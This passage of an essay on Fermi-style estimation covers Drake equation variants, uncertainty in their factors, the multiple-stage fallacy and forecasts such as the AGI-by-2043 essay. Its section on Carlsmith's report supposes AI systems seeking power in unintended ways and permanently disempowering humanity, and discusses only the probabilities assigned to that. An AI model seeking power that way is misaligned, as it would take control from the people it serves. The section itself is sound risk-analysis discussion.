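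Lumina considers both versions of fl implausibly wide and also tried narrower ones. The probability that we are alone in the galaxy is 17 percent with fl fixed at 16 percent, and 23 percent with a moderate spread of mostly low fractions. Both probabilities are still far higher than the result with single numbers. Putting the median of every factor into the first version gives 2,000 civilizations and practically no chance that we are alone.

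A comment on the discussion forum LessWrong, which republished the article, reports a rerun of the Lumina model for 2,000 galaxies, about as many as the Virgo supercluster contains. With the wide lognormal rate, the probability of being alone falls only from 48.5 to 38 percent. With fl fixed at 1, it falls from 10 percent to 0.05 percent. Adding galaxies makes little difference in the first case because fl is the same unknown number in all of them, so if life almost never begins in one galaxy, it almost never begins in the others.

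### Which ranges are defensible

Fodor could also trace six of the very low published values for fl and fi that Sandberg and colleagues had collected, and judged that they had reported four incorrectly. One source gave 10⁻¹⁷ as the chance that a particular polymer would form, not as an estimate of fl. Another derived its low value from the absence of alien probes, so using it to predict whether aliens exist is circular. A value of 10⁻⁵ for fi went back to Carl Sagan, whose actual estimate was 0.1. Fodor found no scientific basis for any of the low values, but did not check the high ones.

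These errors weaken the estimate from published values more than the main one, which takes its range for fl from chemistry. Sandberg and colleagues had already seen signs of this weakness when they resampled the literature to test how much a few estimates mattered. The probability of being alone in the universe varied from 0.2 to 20 percent.

The treatment of outliers matters even when the values are correct. Drawing at random from the published estimates gave a 30 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 percent chance that we are alone in the universe. Fodor's log-uniform ranges, taken from the same literature, gave 96 and 51 percent. If one estimate in fifty is extremely low, a random draw picks it one time in fifty, but a log-uniform range that extends down to it puts most of the probability on orders of magnitude that hardly anyone proposed.

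Fodor's own range for fl, from 0.01 to 1, also has a weakness. It relies on Lineweaver and Davis, who argued in 2002 that because life appeared early on Earth, fl is at least 0.13 for similar planets, with 95 percent confidence. A commenter on the forum pointed out that their calculation started from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which gives fl less than a 0.1 percent chance of being below 0.001 before any evidence is considered. The early appearance of life then changes the odds by less than a factor of 2. Another commenter argued that a lower limit of 0.01 requires knowledge that nobody has, such as proof that short self-copying RNA molecules form easily.

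Fodor complained more broadly that widening the ranges of fractions almost always makes an empty universe more likely, even when the new uncertainty concerns additional ways for life to begin. A commenter on LessWrong replied that requirements that must all be met should be multiplied, but alternative routes should be added. If ten independent routes each had an even chance of being fast enough, the chance that all ten were too slow would be about one in a thousand. Real routes would share much of their chemistry, so their rates would not be independent.

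Extremely wide ranges can determine the answer in advance. Sandberg and colleagues describe an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark, who gave the typical distance between civilizations a log-uniform distribution. The radius of the observable universe is only six orders of magnitude larger than that of the galaxy, and the distance has no upper limit, so nearly all the probability lies beyond what anyone could see. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) proposes a distribution that spreads its weight more slowly over small probabilities, because nobody knows how many conditions intelligence requires. This distribution extends down to 10 to the power −10¹²² and still favors isolation, though Lacki warns against confidence in that conclusion.

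Another LessWrong commenter thought Sandberg and colleagues had sidestepped the dispute. Optimists and pessimists about alien life disagree about the values of the factors, and giving each side a 50 percent chance of being right does not show which side is right. Someone replied that the paper's claim is weaker than either side's, so it needs less evidence. To restore the paradox, someone would have to show that none of the factors is extremely small.

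### What observations add

None of these percentages take into account that nobody has detected another civilization. Sandberg and colleagues also calculated how that fact changes them. Finding nothing around 1,000 stars raises the probability that we are alone only to 53 percent for the galaxy and 39 percent for the universe. If they assume that an older civilization would have settled the galaxy by now, the probabilities rise to 99.6 and 85 percent.

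The update lowers the median of fl by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the observation, but lowers the median of L by about half at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the empty sky is mainly evidence that life is rare, and provides little evidence about whether civilizations soon destroy themselves. This conclusion also depends on the wide range for fl, because the update shifts the most uncertain factor the most.

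Baak and Snoek add humanity's existence as evidence. They count us in N, so a model that predicts far less than one civilization in the observable universe fits badly with the fact that we exist. If the expected number is n, the probability of at least one civilization is 1 − exp(−n), which is below 5 percent when n is below 0.051. They exclude such values, which removes about 24 percent of their draws. The probability that we are alone falls from 48 to 32 percent for the galaxy and from 26 to 2.4 percent for the observable universe. The universe figure again changes much more, because the excluded draws are all at the extreme low end.

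Many researchers reject this use of our existence. Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that observers can only find themselves where life has begun, however rare that is, so our existence is no evidence about how easily life begins. Baak and Snoek reply that one should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began.

We might also see no sign of other civilizations because they are too far away to detect. A commenter made this point about Fodor's preferred inputs, which give only a 6 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. The median result from those inputs is about 10,000 civilizations, or one for every 30 million stars. At the density of stars near the sun, the nearest would typically be about 1,200 light-years away. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that humanity's ordinary radio emissions are detectable from about 60 light-years away.

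In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) calculate the chance of contact directly. In their model, a signal must come from within a limited distance and arrive during the roughly 65 years that people have been able to receive one. Across a wide range of inputs, and even with many habitable planets, the median chance that we would have received a signal by now is under 42 percent. It is under 6 percent if life elsewhere typically takes as long as it did on Earth to develop the technology to send signals. The model covers only signals, so it does not address the stronger form of the paradox, in which civilizations spread from star to star.

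## Adding factors to the Drake equation

Sandberg and colleagues kept Drake's seven factors and found a good chance that we are alone. Many other authors change the list of factors. Some add requirements that few planets meet, which lowers N, and others add ways for life or civilizations to multiply, which raises it. Ćirković (2004) remarks in *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* that an author's version of the equation depends partly on the result the author wants.

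### Requirements that few planets meet

In their book *Rare Earth* (2000), the paleontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee argue that microbes may be common in the galaxy but that complex life, such as animals, is very rare. Their equation estimates the number of planets with complex life. It multiplies the number of stars by the average number of planets in a star's habitable zone and by nine fractions:

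- stars in the part of the galaxy that is safe for life
- stars with planets
- planets that are rocky
- habitable planets on which microbes arise
- planets on which complex life evolves
- the share of a planet's lifetime during which complex life exists
- planets with a large moon
- planetary systems with a giant planet like Jupiter
- planets with few mass extinctions

Ward and Brownlee did not calculate an answer from their equation. With 500 billion stars and one planet in each star's habitable zone, the fractions must multiply to 10⁻¹⁰ to leave 50 planets with complex life, and to 10⁻¹² to leave less than one. Having many factors does not guarantee a product this small. Ward and Brownlee thought the fraction of planets with microbes was unlikely to be small, and astronomers now know that planets, including rocky ones, are common, so these three fractions could be close to 1. Three others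 might be about 0.1: the fraction of stars in the safe part of the galaxy, the fraction of systems with a Jupiter-like planet, and the share of a planet's lifetime with complex life. To leave 50 planets, the fractions for the evolution of complex life, large moons and few mass extinctions would then have to multiply to 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 200 each.

The astronomer David Darling objects that every planet is unusual in some way. An unusual feature of Earth belongs in the equation only if complex life needs it. If animals can evolve without a large moon, the correct value for that factor is 1, however rare large moons are.

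Stern and Gerya (2024), in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*, add two factors. The first, foc, is the fraction of habitable planets that have both continents and oceans. The second, fpt, is the fraction of those planets on which plate tectonics, the movement of large pieces of the crust, has lasted at least 500 million years. They argue that early life needs water but that technology needs dry land, because a species cannot master fire or electricity in the sea. Plate tectonics speeds up evolution by raising mountains, whose erosion feeds the oceans with phosphorus, and by constantly creating and destroying habitats. Their main evidence is that animals appeared on Earth around the time they think modern plate tectonics began, between 1 billion and 541 million years ago. Many geologists think it began more than 2.5 billion years ago, which would weaken the connection.

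Stern and Gerya estimate foc from how much water a planet can have. Water makes up about 0.022 percent of Earth's mass. With less than 0.007 percent, the oceans would be too shallow to sustain plate tectonics, and with more than 0.027 percent, they would flood nearly all the land. Planets might have anywhere from 0 to 55 percent water, so they put foc between 0.0002 and 0.01. For fpt, they estimate that a third of stars have the right chemical composition and that half of rocky planets are too small, which gives at most 0.17.

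They apply these values to the ranges Drake's group used in 1961: R* = 1, fp from 0.2 to 0.5, ne from 1 to 5, fl and fi = 1, fc from 0.1 to 0.2, and L from 1,000 to 100 million years.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| N with the 1961 values | 20 | 50 million |
| foc × fpt | 0.000034 | 0.0017 |
| N with the new terms | 0.0007 | 85,000 |

Stern and Gerya print 200 instead of 20 for the low end of the 1961 range, which makes the low end of their final range about ten times too high. The new terms lower N by a factor of 600 to 30,000.

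Stern and Gerya replace fi with foc × fpt, although they describe this as adding two terms. Replacing fi gives the same result here as adding the terms only because fi was 1. The replacement also implies that intelligence evolves on every living planet with continents, oceans and lasting plate tectonics. An author who had set fi at 10⁻⁵ would get a higher N by making the same replacement.

The value of foc is very uncertain. Stern and Gerya divide the width of the suitable range of water content by the width of the possible range, which treats all amounts as equally likely. If an Earth-sized planet can have between 0.008 and 3.8 percent water, as some models of planet formation suggest, this method gives 0.5 percent. A log-uniform distribution over the same range gives 20 percent. Stern and Gerya also checked their estimate against simulations of planets around small stars and found suitable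 amounts of water on 0.06 to 0.22 percent of them. But *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* (Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan, 2023) cites the same simulations for a share of up to about 10 percent.

### More places and more beginnings

Surveys of habitable planets usually leave out moons. *Detecting exomoons from radial velocity measurements of self-luminous planets* (2023) estimates that every 100 stars have 5 to 7 giant planets in their habitable zones, compared with 5 to 50 Earth-sized planets. *Grand Theft Moons* (Dencs, Dobos and Regály, 2025) simulates the formation of moons around giant planets and finds that 32 percent of the moons in the habitable zone could be habitable. If each giant planet had one large moon, this would add about 2 habitable moons per 100 stars and raise N by 4 to 40 percent. Even with five moons per planet, N would at most triple.

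Worlds with oceans under ice might outnumber Earth-like planets in habitable zones by a thousand to one or more, according to *Brown Dwarf Atmospheres as the Potentially Most Detectable and Abundant Sites* (2019). But multiplying ne by 1,000 makes sense only if these worlds are as likely as Earth to produce civilizations. Lingam and colleagues calculate that if oceans and land were equally favorable, the chance of a technological species arising on land, as ours did, would be only about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. They therefore consider ways oceans could be less favorable. Calculating separate products for land and ocean worlds and adding them is clearer. If ocean worlds are a thousand times as common but each is 100,000 times less likely to produce a civilization, the ocean worlds add 1 percent to N.

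Life could also begin more than once on a planet, or spread from one planet to another. Separate beginnings multiply N only by the number of biospheres that can each produce a civilization, which is probably small. Spreading can raise fl only as far as 1, so its effect depends on the original value of fl. It would not change Drake's estimate, which used an fl of 1, but it could raise N up to a millionfold in an estimate that used 10⁻⁶.

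In *Mistakes in the Drake Equation*, Zubrin (2018) objects that the equation allows each planet only one civilization. With R* = 10, fp = 0.5, L = 50,000 years and 0.2 for each of the other four factors, the Drake equation gives 400 civilizations. Zubrin then assumes that a planet with a mature biosphere produces a new technological species every 20 million years, and gets 5 million civilizations.

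A factor of 25 in this 12,500-fold increase comes from a change in values. Both calculations imply about 2 billion living planets, but in the first only 4 percent of them ever produce a civilization (fi × fc = 0.04), while in the second all of them do. The remaining factor of 500 comes from repetition, since 10 billion years contains 500 intervals of 20 million years. That interval may be much too short, because Earth had land vertebrates for more than 300 million years before humans appeared.

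### Settlement of other systems

In 1980 Walters, Hoover and Kotra added a factor for civilizations that settle other planetary systems. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) reports that Walters and colleagues put the factor at 10 or less, assuming no journey lasts more than 1,000 years.

*Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Fauchez, 2022) shows how much this factor depends on fs, the fraction of stars suitable for settlement. Suppose that every civilization wants to expand and that every star has three neighbors within reach. Each new settlement then has two neighbors left to settle, and founds 2fs more settlements on average. When fs is below 0.5, each wave is smaller than the one before and expansion dies out. Above 0.5, expansion continues until the galaxy runs out of suitable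 stars. Walters and colleagues thought that settlers would need a planet much like their own and set fs at 0.07, which in this example raises N by only 24 percent. Haqq-Misra and Fauchez point out that settlers could build their own habitats in orbit. With fs = 1, a single civilization reaches all 100 billion stars in 35 waves.

The Drake equation multiplies constants, so it assumes that the birth rate of civilizations does not depend on how many already exist. It therefore cannot represent settlement, in which existing civilizations start new ones and growth slows as free stars run out. An astronomer can add settlement as an eighth factor, but its value changes with L, with how long expansion has lasted and with how many free stars remain. In a model by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, settlements die out and other civilizations resettle the empty systems. Under some conditions, the modeled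 galaxy stays partly settled indefinitely.

In Zubrin's calculation, settlement makes the estimate more sensitive to L. If a civilization expands at a constant speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of its age. The number of civilizations is also proportional to L, so the number of settled systems grows with the fourth power of L until the territories overlap. Zubrin gets 2.4 million settled systems if L is 10,000 years and 1.5 billion if L is 50,000 years. In the original equation, the same change in L would raise N only fivefold.

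### Factors that change with time

The Drake equation also doesn't account for changes over the galaxy's history. Ćirković gives an example in which bursts of radiation sterilize most planets during the galaxy's first 11 billion years and then become rare, so fl is one in a million for 11 billion years and 0.9 for the most recent billion. The average fl over the whole period is about 0.07, which gives about 4 civilizations with L = 100,000 years and Ćirković's other values. But civilizations that exist now arose under recent conditions, so the correct figure is 45.

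A more general equation adds up the civilizations born at each past time that still survive:

N(t) = ∫ b(t − a) S(a) da,

where b is the birth rate, S(a) is the fraction of civilizations that survive to age a, and the integral runs over all ages from 0 to t. If the birth rate has been constant for longer than any civilization lasts, this reduces to the birth rate times L, which is the Drake equation. In Ćirković's example, using the recent value of fl is therefore enough when L is 100,000 years. It is not enough when L is 10 billion years. The product then gives 4.5 million civilizations, but only about 450,000 have been born since conditions improved.

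*A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters* (Glade, Ballet and Bastien, 2011) treats the births of civilizations as random events with a constant average rate. The long-run average number of civilizations is exactly Drake's N, so the new form adds only the variation over time. With the 1961 values of one birth every 1,000 years and L = 10,000 years, the galaxy has 10 civilizations on average, give or take about 3. Replacing those values with more recent ones raised the average 70-fold, to 700.

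### Double counting

Adding a factor to the Drake equation makes N too low if an existing factor already accounts for it. As Glade and colleagues note, several of Drake's factors apply only to planets that have passed the earlier steps. A new factor should likewise be the probability that a planet meets the new requirement, given that it has met all the others.

Plate tectonics passes this test with the 1961 values. Drake's group thought each planetary system had 1 to 5 habitable planets, so they cannot have meant only planets with continents and moving plates. An author who defines ne much more strictly may already have counted those requirements.

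Stern and Gerya's terms overlap with stricter definitions of ne in two other ways. Stern and Gerya halve fpt to remove small planets like Mars, but many astronomers count only Earth-sized planets in ne. Their low value for foc also depends on including worlds with up to 55 percent water. Their examples, Jupiter's moons Europa and Callisto, are far outside the habitable zone. If ne already excludes small planets and icy worlds, fpt should be at most 0.33, and an upper limit of 3.8 percent water puts foc between 0.002 and 0.01. The two terms together then lower N by a factor of about 300 to 1,300 instead of 600 to 30,000.

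Multiplying L by a new factor can also count a restriction twice. Ćirković defines L as a civilization's whole lifetime, so he reasonably multiplies it by the fraction of that lifetime during which we could communicate with the civilization. A civilization a billion years older than ours, for example, might no longer use signals we could recognize. But Drake defined L as the time during which a civilization is detectable, so his L already includes this restriction.

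### A standard equation

Molina Molina proposes a standard equation to make such overlaps easier to see:

N = Rs fs np fp nb fb ni fi nc fc L

Rs is the rate of star formation. The letter after each n or f marks one of five levels: stars, planets, biospheres, intelligent species and civilizations. Each n is an average number, such as the number of biospheres per planet, and each f is the fraction that meets the requirements at that level. An author can split any f into separate fractions, one for each requirement. The planetary fraction, for example, becomes the product of the fractions of planets that are rocky, habitable and inhabited. Setting the extra terms to 1 gives Drake's equation.

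This would give Stern and Gerya an obvious place for their two terms, next to any existing requirement that might overlap with them. It also allows values above 1, so it can include several moons with life around one planet or several civilizations founded by one species. But different authors could still define "habitable" differently, and fp and fi no longer mean what they do in Drake's equation. Molina Molina also derives the equation from a model galaxy in which stars form at a constant rate and the fractions never change, so the equation cannot represent Ćirković's example or self-reinforcing settlement.

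### Comparison with disagreement over values

The 1961 values put N between 20 and 50,000,000, a range of 6.4 orders of magnitude. Published estimates of N span about 11.5 orders of magnitude, although some of that spread probably comes from different definitions of the factors.

| Change to the equation | Effect on N, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Random births at a constant rate | 0 |
| Habitable moons | Up to +0.5 |
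| Late rise in fl, in Ćirković's example | +1.1 |
| Settlement, Walters and colleagues | Up to +1 |
| Settlement, Zubrin | +2.5 |
| Repeated civilizations, Zubrin | +2.7 |
| Continents, oceans and plate tectonics | −2.8 to −4.5 |
| Rare Earth fractions | −10 to −12 |
| Settlement of every star | Up to +11 |

Only the Rare Earth fractions and the settlement of every star change N by more than the 1961 disagreement over values did. These new factors make extreme answers possible, but only at certain values. The Rare Earth result requires extremely low values for fractions that nobody has measured, and settlement fills the galaxy only if fs is high enough.

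L accounted for five of the 6.4 orders of magnitude of disagreement in 1961. The other six factors together accounted for only 1.4, a 25-fold range. Stern and Gerya's terms, repeated civilizations and Zubrin's version of settlement each change N by more than a factor of 25. So for someone who is confident about L and accepts the other 1961 ranges, the choice of factors affects N more than their values do.

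## Splitting an event into stages

Several factors in the Drake equation are the fractions of planets that pass successive steps, from life to intelligence to communication. Forecasters use the same structure for events that can happen only once. They list the stages that must come before the event, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities.

The multiplication follows the product rule of probability, which for three stages is

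P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

where P(B given A) is the probability of B if A has happened. The rule is exact however closely the stages are connected, as long as each probability takes the earlier stages into account. Suppose five trains run on the same line, and there is an even chance of a strike, which is the only thing that could stop them. The first train has a 50 percent chance of running. If it runs, there is no strike and the other four are certain to run, so the probability that all five run is 50 percent. Someone who forgets the connection and multiplies five probabilities of 50 percent gets 3 percent.

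Splitting an event into stages should not change its probability. If someone gives an event a 50 percent chance and splits it into two equally likely stages, each stage needs about 71 percent, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. With ten stages, each needs about 93 percent. People who estimate the stages one at a time may not make this adjustment. If they give every stage 80 percent, the same event gets 33 percent when split into five stages and 11 percent when split into ten. The values matter about as much as the number of stages, since raising all ten from 80 to 90 percent brings the answer back up to 35 percent.

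### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy" to list many stages, multiply their probabilities and conclude that an event is very unlikely. He describes three errors that make the estimated probability too low.

One mistake is failing to condition each probability on the earlier stages having happened. Conditioning is hard even for people who know the product rule, because they have to imagine that several surprising things have already happened and work out how much those surprises would have changed their minds. Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

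People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. If they assign a moderate probability to every stage, a skeptic can make any event look unlikely by listing more stages. Yudkowsky considers this especially dangerous for people who have read a lot about overconfidence, since they hesitate to say 90 percent even when it is correct.

The remaining error is to ignore routes to the event that skip a listed stage. The product is the probability that the event and every listed stage happen, so the event's true probability is higher if such routes exist.

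Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the editor of the news site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave each a 50 percent chance. Multiplying the six chances gives 1.6 percent, which Silver reported as 2 percent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages and still had to collect enough delegates and win the convention. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance that he would do both, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Trump won the nomination.

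Conditioning explains only part of the error. Replacing Silver's last two values with the markets' single figure of 74 percent raises the original estimate from 1.6 to 4.6 percent. Even that correction may be too large, because the markets' figure reflected the size of Trump's victories and the weakness of his remaining opponents, as well as the fact that he had passed four stages. The first four values had a bigger effect on the answer. With 70 percent for every stage, the estimate would have been 12 percent.

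Silver was also slow to revise the forecast. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* says that about six months before he accepted that Trump would win, he still put the odds at "higher than 0 but (considerably) less than 20 percent". Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports a figure of 12 or 13 percent in early January 2016. By then, according to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favor him, and by early February his victory was almost inevitable. A flat 50 percent per stage does not reflect how passing the early stages had made the later ones easier.

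According to Morris's summary, Silver explained the error by saying he had turned subjective odds into percentages without a formal statistical model. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, so there were too few past contests to build one. Trump's victory is six times as probable under an estimate of 12 percent as under one of 2 percent, so it is evidence against Silver's numbers. But it can't show that splitting the question caused the error, because someone who had guessed 2 percent directly would have been just as wrong.

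### The case for multiplying stages

Defenders of the method point out that the product rule is a theorem, so an estimate that uses it can be too low only if some stages are optional or some conditional probabilities are too low. Critics can check each stage for both faults, but calling the whole method a fallacy lets them skip that work.

Jeff Kaufman made a similar complaint when Yudkowsky cited his estimate for cryonics as an extreme case of the fallacy. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more examples of splitting an event into stages, and whether it had helped, before anyone called it a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting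 competition, reported that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

Businesses also use this method to predict what share of the people who see an advertisement will visit a website, fill in a form and buy something. These predictions work fairly well, but businesses have two advantages over forecasters of new technology: every buyer passes through each stage, and the business can measure the rate at each one.

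A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how difficult conditioning becomes with a long list. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3 percent chance that a person would be successfully frozen and stay frozen. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make the later stages more likely, including the development of technology to revive people. Adjusting each of Kaufman's 30 or so stages for every such explanation is daunting, and a shorter list leaves fewer adjustments to get wrong.

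### Separate routes to the same event

The opposite mistake makes an event look too likely. If several independent routes lead to the same event, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the probability that they all fail. For ten routes with a 5 percent chance each, this is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

Moderate probabilities now raise the estimate. If each of the ten routes really has a 0.5 percent chance but the forecaster is reluctant to go below 5, the total comes out at about 40 percent when it should be about 5. Even if 5 percent is right for each route, the total may be little more than 5 percent if the routes are not independent, for example because all ten need the same scientific breakthrough. The forecaster may also have overlooked a requirement that all the routes share.

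People rarely do this calculation explicitly. More often, they list many ways something could happen and leave the impression that it probably will. Because they don't give a probability for each way, nobody can check whether their estimates are too high.

### Ten conditions for transformative AI by 2043

The best-known use of the method in AI forecasting is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate how likely it is that, by 2043, AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They call this transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI). It is a stricter standard than Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, and they would have given higher probabilities for a looser one.

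They list ten conditions and estimate the probability of each, given the ones before it. The last column multiplies the probabilities so far.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
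| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

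Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that the combined probability could exceed 10 percent only if the probabilities of the individual conditions were unreasonably high. If ten conditions were equally probable, each would need a probability of 79 percent for the combined figure to reach 10 percent, and 93 percent for it to reach 50 percent.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" anticipates the charge that it commits the multiple-stage fallacy. It replies that its probabilities are conditional, and that its estimate for chips and electricity would be much lower if it had not assumed the earlier conditions. It also rejects the charge of overconfidence, arguing that the product is small because every condition is uncertain. But this is close to the error Yudkowsky describes, since moderate probabilities for ten conditions seem cautious but together amount to more than 99 percent confidence that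 transformative AGI will not arrive by 2043.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one commenter called the argument "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it requires too many things to happen together. Cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms can substitute for each other. On a logarithmic scale these improvements add, and only their total has to be large enough. The commenter compared the forecast to adding five independent quantities that each follow a bell curve. The probability that their sum is above average is one half, but the probability that every quantity is above its own average is only 1 in 32. Using conditional probabilities does not fix this, because the five requirements are not all necessary.

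The commenter later called this criticism partly unfair, because the cost estimate does allow for algorithms much more efficient than the brain. It was then unclear what the separate conditions for algorithms and fast learning were meant to add.

The cost condition has the lowest probability, and much of the discussion was about it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ computer operations per second, and that an early AGI might need from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵. The same commenter tested this range on driving. If driving uses at least 1 percent of the brain, a self-driving car should need at least 10¹⁸ operations per second, but existing ones use about 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument, but replied that self-driving cars still adapt to new places much less well than people do. He estimated that lowering the assumed requirement by one or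 two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16 percent. This would raise the final answer to at most 0.9 percent.

Other commenters found errors in the conditional probabilities. The estimate for war depends heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where one company made all the most advanced AI chips. But an earlier condition already assumes a massive increase in chip production, and much of the new production could be elsewhere. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they might have relied too much on the current location of factories. The estimate for depressions assumes a 10 percent chance of one and a 50 percent chance that it would derail progress. A commenter who saw no sign that past financial crises had slowed AI research put the chance of derailment at about 10 percent. Neither correction matters much, because removing war and depressions from the list entirely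 raises the total only to 0.6 percent.

A change in structure had a far larger effect. One commenter noticed that the list has five conditions for bad surprises and none for good ones. Good surprises might include an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs by an early and expensive AGI, or an economic boom that attracts investment. The commenter gave each a 5 percent chance of putting the world back on track, so the chance of at least one doing so is about 14 percent. Adding them raises the forecast from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent without changing any of the original ten values. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called the change "very reasonable" and acknowledged that it gives much higher numbers.

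Changing a single value in the table could not have raised the forecast this much. Even if the cost condition were certain, the forecast would be only 2.5 percent. But the new version is open to the opposite objection, since giving each good surprise a moderate chance like 5 percent makes a list of separate routes look too promising. With 1 percent for each, the forecast is about 3 percent. The commenter also conceded that a good surprise may not be enough if the world is decades behind schedule.

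Changing several values together can have just as large an effect. Another commenter thought that researchers probably already had the necessary algorithms and a fast enough way to learn, that chip production was probably already sufficient, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could write text for far less than $25 an hour. Treating all four conditions as certain, which is equivalent to leaving them off the list, gives 23 percent.

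### What events to late 2026 have tested

The strongest evidence so far concerns the algorithms. AI agents in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. This supports a probability well above 60 percent for the algorithms. These achievements are weaker evidence about fast learning and cost, because those conditions cover nearly all work. Sanders's example of a hard case was a swimming instructor, who can't practice on thousands of simulated children and expect real ones to behave the same way. Progress in software is even weaker evidence about cheap robots.

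None of the five derailments has stopped AI development, but this is a weak test because only about three and a half of the twenty years have passed. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding all five has risen from 38 to 45 percent. With the other values unchanged, the forecast rises from 0.40 to 0.47 percent.

Sanders named clearer tests for 2030, based on self-driving cars. If self-driving taxis are common across the United States but rare elsewhere, he will keep his forecast the same. If they still struggle with crowded parking lots, he will lower it. If they can quickly learn the roads and rules of new countries, he will raise it substantially.

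### Dividing catastrophe or dividing safety

If a forecaster splits an event into stages and gives each stage a moderate probability, the event will look unlikely. The same happens to the event's opposite if the forecaster splits that instead. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, estimates the risk that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It gives six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

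| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause enormous damage | 65% |
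| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent, and other researchers have rebuilt the model with probabilities that change over time.

Critics say the 80 percent for incentives is too low, because companies already spend billions of dollars on AI agents. Others reply that the premise covers only systems that meet Carlsmith's definition, and that companies might prefer a different design. Raising this value to 100 percent increases the risk only from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. Being more pessimistic about every premise has a larger effect. Adding five percentage points to the last premise and ten to each of the others raises the risk to 13 percent. Carlsmith's reviewers tended to be pessimistic or optimistic about several premises at once, although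 there were too few reviewers to establish a firm pattern.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reverses the framing. He thinks survival requires many things to go right. Researchers have to learn how to make advanced AI safe, the organizations that build it have to use that knowledge, and the wider world has to give them the chance. A failure at any of these points could be enough to cause catastrophe. If safety had six requirements with the same probabilities as Carlsmith's six premises, the chance of safety would be 5 percent and the risk 95 percent.

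Both calculations follow the rules of probability, so the choice between them depends on which items are really necessary. AI systems might take over even if companies had no strong incentive to build the kind Carlsmith describes, in which case his estimate is too low. Humanity might survive some of the failures on Soares's list, perhaps because a careless company's AI turns out to be harmless or others stop it in time. The risk would then be lower than Soares's framing suggests.

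However, the reversed framing does not explain most of the disagreement between them. When Soares reviewed Carlsmith's report, he merged some of the premises but otherwise followed the same argument, and he put the risk at 77 percent or more. Some other reviewers used the same premises and got less than 1 percent. These estimates differ by about two orders of magnitude, and nearly all of that difference comes from the probabilities the reviewers assigned to the premises.

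## Comparing rival versions of the same estimate

Carlsmith's reviewers worked from the same list of premises, but most rival estimates differ in both their factors and the values they assign to them. To separate the effects of these differences, an analyst has to run several versions of the estimate and compare the answers. Sensitivity analysis, the usual way to find an estimate's weak points, uses only one version.

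### What sensitivity analysis leaves out

The simplest kind of sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. In NASA's piano tuner calculation, halving the share of families that own a piano halves the answer. Halving the number of tunings per piano would do the same, but the analysis cannot show this because NASA's calculation has no such input.

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, come from varying all the inputs together. They divide the variance of the answer, which is the square of its standard deviation, among the inputs. The first-order index of an input X is

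S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the answer and E[Y | X] is its average for a given value of X. If the index is 0.4, learning the value of X would remove 40 percent of the variance on average. The total index also includes the variance that X causes by interacting with other inputs.

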